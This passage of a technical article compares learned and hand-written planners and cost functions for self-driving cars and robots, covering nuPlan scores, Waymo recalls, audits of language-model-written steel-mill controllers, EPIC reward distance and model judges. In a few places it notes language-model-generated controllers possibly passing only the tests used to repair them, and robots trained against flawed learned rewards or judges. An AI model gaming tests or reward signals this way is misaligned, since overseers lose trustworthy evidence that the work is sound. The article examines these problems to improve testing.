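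The table gives scores out of 100 on 1,118 scenarios known as Val14.

| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, non-reactive | Closed loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | Written | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Written | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | Replay | 100 | 94 | 80 |

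PDM-Open was the best at predicting human driving and among the worst at driving. Its small errors accumulated until the car left the road.

PDM-Closed had an important advantage because its scoring rules closely resemble nuPlan's own metric. *MDG* (2025) marks it in a results table as a method that uses prior knowledge or rules about scoring. The reactive traffic also follows a version of IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that this may unfairly favour IDM as a planner. The fairest comparison in the table is therefore between plain IDM and PlanCNN in non-reactive traffic. IDM has neither advantage there and still scored higher, but only by 76 to 73.

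The tests also gave every planner a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users. PDM-Closed can't change lanes. A recorded human path can't respond when other cars behave differently, so PDM-Closed's lead over it in reactive traffic doesn't mean that the planner drives better than people.

### Learned planners in 2025 and 2026

Learned planners have since caught up on Val14, although not all of them have. These scores come from publications of 2025 and 2026.

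| Planner | Type | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Written | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Flow Planner | Learned | 90.4 | 83.3 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| CaRL | Learned by reinforcement | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned by reinforcement | Not given | 93.8 |
| FlowDrive* | Learned, with written post-processing | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Mosaic | Written and learned planners combined | 95.6 | 94.2 |

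The Flow Planner scores appear in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026). *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists GIGAFLOW as the only purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in reactive traffic, but GIGAFLOW's code isn't public. The two planners trained with reinforcement learning did much better in reactive traffic than the other two learned planners. Both still needed a reward, so their designers faced the problems that Knox and colleagues describe.

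How the planners rank also depends on the test. On Test14-hard, a set of scenarios chosen because PDM-Closed performs poorly on them, a learned planner called Diffusion Planner scores 76.0 to PDM-Closed's 65.1 in non-reactive traffic, but 69.2 to PDM-Closed's 75.2 in reactive traffic. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the IDM traffic with learned traffic that behaves more like real drivers, and reports that this shows the advantages of learned planners in complex situations more clearly.

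In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) used his own cost for comfort, speed, and distance from the path and other road users instead of copying the metric. His best hand-coded planner on Val14 scored 90.0 in non-reactive traffic and 90.4 in reactive traffic. He tuned the weights against the official score on 84 training scenarios, so some advantage remains.

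His second experiment tested written costs more directly, because the written and learned planners had the same imperfect view of the road. He took UniAD, a learned system that drives from camera images, and replaced only its planner with each of 16 written ones. The weights came from another dataset and were not tuned for this simulator. Nine of the written planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. It hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner, but it did no better against cars that steered towards it.

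UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and the best of the written planners completed the route in 31 of them. So at least 17% of those crashes were avoidable with the perception UniAD already had. The result doesn't extend to all learned planners, since WA-JEPA, a newer learned system, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

### A written check over two planners

Le Large and colleagues let PDM-Closed and the learned FlowDrive* each propose a path. A hand-written verifier rejects any path on which it predicts a collision within two seconds that would be the car's fault. A scoring function then chooses between the paths that remain. If the verifier rejects both, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s², without a further check.

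In the tests, each planner alone caused 25 collisions, and the combination caused 16. The verifier and the stronger braking both contributed to this reduction. If a car brakes without delay, it can stop for a stationary obstacle within the distance it would otherwise cover in two seconds, provided its speed in m/s is no more than four times its braking rate in m/s². At 8 m/s² on a dry road, the limit is 32 m/s, or about 115 km/h. At the original planners' braking rate of 4.05 m/s², it is about 58 km/h.

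The scoring function has what the paper calls a safety gate, which multiplies the rest of the score by a collision score, but the collision score never falls below 0.5 for a stationary obstacle. Suppose one path would hit a pole in three seconds but otherwise scores 0.9, and a slow, safe path scores 0.4. The first path gets 0.45 and ranks higher. The verifier should reject it a second later if the car has detected the pole. Avoiding the pole is therefore a hard limit only in the verifier, since the scoring function just penalizes hitting it.

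### Correcting a whole fleet

Waymo's recalls show how much of a fleet one error can affect. Its February 2024 recall covered 444 cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), and its June 2026 recall covered 3,871. Waymo owns all its cars and can make sure each one gets a correction, but Tesla's correction reached a car only when the owner installed the new firmware.

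A correction for one kind of object may not help with another. Eight days before the collision with the pole, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars hitting objects such as gates and chains. It cited seven such collisions, and Waymo later reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024, six months after the pole correction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected or responded to these barriers, and didn't link them to damage scores.

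The software update for poles reached every affected car in six days, but the update for gates took seven weeks, from 7 November to 26 December. The last reported collision happened during those seven weeks, so the car may still have had the old version. Engineers need to know which version each car has to judge whether a correction works while it is still being rolled out.

The 2026 recall concerned how Waymo's software weighed one hazard against another. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its software was "inappropriately prioritizing" other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a specification error, such as a weight that is too high, and the second a perception error. Raising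 the priority of construction zones could also have side effects, such as a car staying in its lane when it should swerve around debris.

Waymo first responded with a rule restricting freeway driving until it had found and addressed the causes. It had also restricted freeway driving in April, after six cases in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. It lifted those restrictions after making changes to improve how the cars responded to closures, and the Bay Area cases followed in May. Such a restriction works whether the fault is in a written cost or a learned planner, but it also keeps cars off roads they could have driven safely.

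The 2025 and 2026 reports contain little about how Waymo combines learned planning with written checks. They mention detection, priorities, software updates and "operational protocols", but not which parts are learned or whether a separate program can reject a planned path. NHTSA publishes the reports, but Waymo supplies the information. Waymo claims that its 2024 software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting gates and chains, but gives no collision rate or outside test. Waymo had not yet deployed the remedy for construction zones when it filed the report on 17 June 2026, so there was no result to confirm.

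## Testing and maintaining specifications

Suppose an engineer raises the weight for carrying a cup over a laptop from 2 to 5. Before the robot uses the new cost function, she needs to know whether the change works and whether it breaks anything else. Programmers use automated tests to check both, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers built such tests for robot and control code that language models had written. One of the most detailed examples tests code that controls a steel mill rather than a robot, but the same methods would work on the cup's cost function.

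### Auditing a steel-rolling controller

A rolling mill flattens a hot steel slab in a series of passes. Before each pass, a controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had language models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, write such controllers in Python and improve them in a simulator. They then wrote 11 requirements and audited 174 controllers with four methods:

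- 29 structural checks read the code without running it. They look for faults such as missing return values, unguarded divisions and forbidden file access.
- Interval analysis takes the possible range of each input and works out the range of each output.
- A solver called Z3 searches for an input that breaks a requirement. If it can show that there is none, the requirement holds for every permitted input.
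- Property tests run the controller on 207 inputs, of which 200 are random and seven hand-picked, and check each result.

Interval analysis is quick but often gives ranges that are too wide. In the cup example, a path is 1.0 to 2.2 m long, with 0 to 0.3 m over the laptop. With a weight of 2 on the distance over the laptop, interval analysis puts the cost between 1.0 and 2.8. The true maximum is 2.2, because the 2.2 m detour never crosses the laptop. Interval analysis overestimates it because it treats the two measurements as independent. For a similar reason, it couldn't confirm for 55% of the steel controllers that the thickness reduction stayed within its limits.

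A solver can prove properties that no number of tests can. For example, to prove that a cost never falls when more of the path crosses the laptop, it would compare two copies of the cost function whose inputs have the same path length but different distances over the laptop. Siboni and colleagues used this method for requirements such as "a higher rolling force never leads to a higher speed".

Z3 proved that all 174 controllers meet three safety requirements: they never roll the slab thinner than its target, exceed the mill's limit for one pass or request a negative reduction. The controller with the highest score passed 62 of 65 checks, and the other three checks gave only warnings. The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller, so an engineer could run it after every edit.

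### A safe controller that never finished

The same controller failed to finish 5 of 42 jobs that lay outside the conditions used to develop it. One job was to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. The controller reached 5.400015 mm, which left 3.400015 mm to remove, 0.000015 mm more than the largest permitted pass. The code finishes a slab in one pass only if the remaining amount is within that limit, so the controller instead used its formula for gentle passes and requested 0.5 mm. The simulated mill ignores passes below 1 mm, so the slab's thickness did not change, and the controller repeated the request until the job ran out of passes.

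It met every safety requirement throughout, because a slab that stays at 5.4 mm never gets too thin. The list had no requirement that the controller make progress. Siboni and colleagues suggest one that would have caught the fault:

```python
if remaining >= 1.0 and largest_allowed >= 1.0:
    assert reduction >= 1.0      # all in millimetres
```

The audit covered only targets between 5 and 15 mm, but the fault also occurs within that range. For example, at a thickness of 7.05 mm and a target of 5 mm, the controller requests 0.7 mm. The random tests would probably have missed the fault even with the new requirement. Judging by the published code, it appears only when the slab is thinner than about 10 mm and the grain of the steel is already as fine as its target. If the 200 inputs are spread evenly over the permitted ranges, the chance that any meets both conditions is about 3%. Hand-picked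 inputs near the end of a job would be much more useful here than extra random ones.

A cup-carrying robot also needs a requirement to deliver the cup, because an arm that stops moving beside the laptop would still satisfy a rule against spilling on it. The temporal-logic rules described earlier can express this requirement, for example as "eventually, within 60 seconds, the cup is at its target".

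The requirements also covered what the controller requested, not what happened as a result. In 81 simulated jobs, the best controller exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 times for a simple hand-written one.

The audit itself had errors. Wrong test inputs made 22 safe controllers look unsafe. When the program that translated Python for Z3 met an assignment it couldn't translate, it kept the variable's old value. As a result, Z3 produced invalid proofs for 63 controllers that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. One of these was the best controller, which requests 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. Another proof succeeded for all 174 controllers because it compared a fixed formula with itself. After the correction, it succeeded for 98. An engineer can guard against false passes by checking that a controller with a known fault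 fails the audit.

### Three tests for the cup

An engineer could write these tests for the cup's cost function:

```python
def test_laptop_path_costs_more():
    for detour in (1.4, 2.2):          # before and after the chair moves
        assert cost(length=1.0, over=0.3) > cost(length=detour, over=0)

def test_closer_laptop_never_lowers_cost():
    # same path; more of it is over the laptop as the laptop moves closer
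    costs = [cost(length=1.0, over=m) for m in (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3)]
    assert costs == sorted(costs)

def test_rule_changes_a_plan():
    assert any(plan(scene) != plan(scene, laptop_term=False)
               for scene in recorded_scenes)
```

The last test runs the whole system on recorded camera images, with and without the laptop term, and requires a different path in at least one scene. Each test catches an error that the other two miss:

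| Error | Laptop path costs more | Closer laptop never lowers cost | Rule changes a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 2, too low once the chair has moved | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Crossing costs 1.6 minus the metres over the laptop | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Weight of 5, but the object detector now outputs "computer" instead of "laptop" | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the second row, the penalty is larger for clipping the laptop's corner than for crossing its middle. The spin penalty in Eureka's published reward had the same kind of fault, because it was largest just above the speed limit. The third row resembles the kitchen benchmark's slow-down zone, whose settings looked right but never affected the robot.

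The tests contain preferences too. The engineer who included the 2.2 m detour decided that it was worth taking. If the user would rather have her coffee sooner, the test is wrong, and so is any cost function that passes it.

### Tests and solvers that guide the language model

In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi (2026) used tests to improve code as well as judge it. In their system, one language model writes a controller that drives a simulated robot across a map, and a test suite reports every failure and its cause. A second model, GPT-4o, then edits the code. If one edit doesn't solve the problem, GPT-4o changes the prompt, and the first model writes a new controller. Each model had five runs of up to 20 rounds.

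| Model that wrote the controller | Runs that passed in the first round | Round by which all five runs had passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 15 |

Repeated testing helped, since every run ended with a controller that passed. But the same tests were used to guide the repairs and to judge them, so some controllers may have improved only on those tests. A second set of tests, withheld from the models, would show how many did.

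The map is another weak point. A program converts the user's picture into a grid of free and blocked cells, tries many settings and keeps the grid with the highest score. The score adds 2.5 points for each unit of clearance and subtracts 0.02 for each unit of path length, so one more unit of clearance offsets 125 more units of path length. If a setting erases a small obstacle as noise, both the clearance and the score may increase. Tests that use the same grid couldn't detect the missing obstacle.

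NeSyRo, a system from Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, checks a program before the robot runs it. A language model writes a specification of the task and a program, and a solver looks for places where the program breaks the specification. If there are any, the model rewrites the program. NeSyRo then gives each step a score:

confidence = plausibility × logic

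A language model estimates the plausibility. The logic score is 1 if a planner finds that the step is possible given what the robot has observed, and 0 otherwise. If the confidence is too low, for example because the robot doesn't know whether a drawer is locked, the language model writes a short program to find out. This program goes through the same checks, and then the robot runs it. Afterward, the language model rewrites only the uncertain step.

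The paper reports a 46.2% improvement in task success over Code as Policies, and in real-world tests the robot could carry out more than 86.8% of the relevant actions. However, like T3 Planner's robustness check, the solver can't detect a requirement that is missing from the specification. In the paper's system, the same language model also writes both the specification and the program.

### Testing a learned cost

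The three cup tests also work on a learned cost, because they only call the cost function and the planner. But a structural check is of little use on a neural network, so engineers rely more on testing the network's behaviour.

One common test, similar to PlanIt's evaluation, counts how often the learned cost agrees with human comparisons that engineers kept out of the training data. A good average can hide a serious error in a rare situation. If only 3 of 100 comparisons involve a laptop, a cost that gets all three wrong and everything else right still scores 97%. It therefore helps to score the laptop comparisons separately and to collect more of them.

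Scenario tests run the planner in fixed scenes, such as the one with the moved chair. Engineers can also have an optimiser find the best-scoring paths, then check them for bad behaviour. In the section on corrections, two chair layouts left the robot with a weight of 1.0 on length and −0.9 on metres over the laptop. With those weights, this search would immediately return the longest path the planner could produce. Held-out comparisons might never reveal the problem, because nobody would think to include such a path.

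A robot can behave well in a test even if its cost function is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three outcomes. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the robot has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. It correctly chooses A when A is available, but otherwise it chooses C, the worst of the three. In the cup example, A could be taking the detour, B stopping to ask, and C crossing the laptop. A test can also make a correct reward look wrong, if the learning program fails to learn good behaviour from it.

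### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues therefore compare reward functions directly, with a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes "shaping", which is a bonus for approaching a goal that the robot loses again when it moves away. Shaping can speed up learning but doesn't change which behaviour is best. The corrected reward for a step is

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

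- $s$, $a$ and $s'$ are the state before the step, the action and the state after it.
- $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

The distance between two rewards depends on the correlation ρ of their corrected values over a sample of steps:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

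It is 0 if the two always rise and fall together in proportion, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

A sample for the cup could contain equal numbers of three kinds of step: staying still, moving 10 cm over the bare table and moving 10 cm over the laptop. The right weight is 5, so the cost function should assign these steps values of 0, 0.1 and 0.6. In this simple case, the correction only shifts all the values by a constant, which doesn't affect the correlation.

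| Learned cost | Cost of the three steps | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Everything doubled | 0, 0.2, 1.2 | 0 |
| Weight of 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Laptop ignored | 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 |
| Weight of −5 | 0, 0.1, −0.4 | 0.99 |

EPIC correctly treats the doubled cost as equivalent and the reversed sign as almost the opposite. A weight of 2 sends the cup over the laptop once the chair has moved, yet its distance of 0.09 looks harmless. The distances also depend heavily on the sample, and all four would be 0 if it contained no steps over the laptop.

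Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much reward the robot can lose by following the wrong function. The limit is

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\times D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the reward, and K is at least 1 and grows if the sample covers the robot's actual movements poorly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the distance is multiplied by at least 1,600 times the size of the reward, so only a tiny distance guarantees much. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is sound, which roughly means that a small distance doesn't ensure a small loss in proportion to what is at stake. An exact calculation also needs every possible step, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out, so for a real robot engineers have to use a sample.

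EPIC's main practical difficulty is that it requires a second reward for comparison, and someone who could write down the right cost function for the cup wouldn't need to learn it. It seems more useful for comparing a learned cost function before and after retraining. A large distance on ordinary movements would show that the update had changed more than it should.

### When a model judges the result

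Scenario tests increasingly use a vision-language model to judge from a recording whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing scores 0.5. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact. Models built specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general model except the smallest.

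The harm from accepting failed attempts as successes depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of successes and 64% of failures, an average of 0.77. If the robot succeeds in 200 of 1,000 attempts, the detector accepts 180 successes and 288 failures, so most of the attempts it accepts are failures. If the robot succeeds in 900 of 1,000, only 36 of the 846 accepted attempts are failures.

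FailBench tests whether the robot completed its task, not whether it respected a preference while doing so. The detectors did best when the outcome depended on which object had moved, so they might notice a cup passing over a laptop more easily than a gripper that barely touches a screw. This is a guess, because Navasardyan and colleagues didn't test it.

Errors in a judge get worse when a robot trains on its outputs. Li and colleagues describe a study in which training against a learned reward model raised task success by 10.2 percentage points but also raised the rate of handling the wrong object by 10.9 points. Judges written as code can also fail. An audit of seven simulation benchmarks found 22 bugs, including a check that counted a bottle knocked off a table as placed in a bin. After the corrections, one method's success rate on a set of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%.

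### Changing one preference

Suppose the user decides that the cup may pass over the laptop when its lid is closed. The two forms of cost need different work:

| Step | Written cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make the change | Edit a condition | Collect corrections or comparisons with the lid closed |
| Provide the input | A function that detects whether the lid is closed | A feature or image that shows the lid |
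| Update the cost | Review the edit | Retrain |
| Check the new behaviour | Add a test with a closed lid | Add held-out comparisons and a scene with a closed lid |
| Check the old behaviour | Rerun all the tests | Rerun all the tests and the old comparisons |

The edit to the code can be a single line:

```python
w = 0 if lid_state(laptop) == "closed" else 5
```

If the camera can't see the lid, the robot treats it as open, which is the safer choice. But the line depends on the function `lid_state`, and if a new version returns "shut" instead of "closed", the robot will take the detour every time. Because the line itself is unchanged, only a test that runs it together with `lid_state` would catch the error.

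The example for the learned cost is the robot from the section on corrections, after the user has corrected it twice. Its weights are −0.2 for length and −0.6 for metres over the laptop. Suppose an engineer has already split the laptop feature into open-lid and closed-lid features, both starting at −0.6. The table shows what happens in the original layout as the user corrects the robot further.

| Correction | Weights: length, open, closed | Path with open lid | Path with closed lid |
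|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | −0.2, −0.6, −0.6 | Detour | Detour |
| Closed lid: take the direct path | −0.6, −0.6, −0.3 | Over the laptop | Over the laptop |
| Open lid: take the detour | −0.2, −0.9, −0.3 | Detour | Detour |
| Closed lid: take the direct path | −0.6, −0.9, 0 | Detour | Over the laptop |

The first correction does what the user asked but also sends the cup over open laptops, because it changes the weight on length, which both situations share. The robot handles both situations correctly only after the third correction. Retraining on the old and new answers together would reduce this problem, but someone would have to keep the old answers. The user gave each correction without touching any code, which is the main advantage of the learned version once the lid feature exists.

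A language model can also edit the code for the user. *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for controlling robot swarms by hand gestures that lets users describe a change in words, even while the robots are running. The language model edits the code for that behaviour, and the system saves a snapshot and compiles the new code before accepting it. If the code fails to compile or causes an error on a robot, the system prompts the language model to repair it. These checks catch code that can't run, but they would not catch code that runs without errors and sends the swarm the wrong way.

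Rerunning tests can take more work than any other step, for both written code and learned cost functions. The first two cup tests take a fraction of a second, but for a test on a real arm, someone has to refill the cup and put everything back. As Li and colleagues note, version control can restore a program but not a robot's surroundings. The new version also has to reach every vehicle in a fleet, which took Waymo seven weeks in one case.

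### Maintaining a library of robot skills

The best evidence on maintaining specifications comes from skill libraries, in which a robot's language model stores code and notes from earlier tasks to reuse later. Most of this evidence is about whether the robot completes a task rather than how it moves, but a library of preference functions would probably have similar problems.

Testing new entries before storing them can raise success rates considerably. RoboBridge replaces an entry only if the new version does better in validation runs. Li and colleagues report that without this check, its success rate fell from 83% to 69% on one set of tasks and from 94% to 63% on another. When it could add entries but not revise them, the rates were 44% and 57%.

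A change can pass such a check and still do harm. In DynaHarness, another of the surveyed systems, a revision extended a routine for microwaves to every kitchen fixture. The revision passed the check on the cases it was meant to improve, but the system had 79 fewer successes in the next full evaluation on tasks that involved placing objects on a stove. The successes returned when the researchers reversed the change. The engineer with the cup should therefore rerun all her tests, not just the ones about laptops.

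A library can also get worse at some tasks as it grows. ASPIRE, a system in which coding agents share their repairs, averaged 4.7% success on ten long tasks with an empty library and 30.5% with one built from 90 earlier tasks. But on one of the ten, turning on a stove and placing a pot on it, success fell from 68% to 26% as the library grew from 50 to 90 earlier tasks. In another project, an agent had 57 changes accepted over 123 rounds, but all 486 attempts at its target task failed. People made 113 repairs to the surrounding software, about twice the number of accepted changes.

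Stored code can become out of date when the robot's surroundings change. In one benchmark, code's success rate fell from 94.4% in new trials to 9% when the camera moved, because the program didn't check the camera's position. A vision-language-action (VLA) model trained on the code's successful runs still succeeded 69% of the time. A learned policy can therefore sometimes keep working after a change that breaks written code, although this may not be true of learned cost functions.

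Li and colleagues found no robot study that changed the camera, the robot, its physics or its software functions in a controlled way and then measured how much of a stored code library still worked. The closest figures are for moving skills to a new robot. An agent guided by skills from simulation used 6.58 million tokens (the units of text a language model processes) to learn to lift a can, compared with 61.94 million without those skills. These figures cover a single move to a new robot and don't include the engineers' time. The open problems that Li and colleagues list for the field include comparing the same knowledge stored as code, as a document and as trained weights. None of the studies described here measured what it takes to keep a written preference and a learned one working over months of changes.
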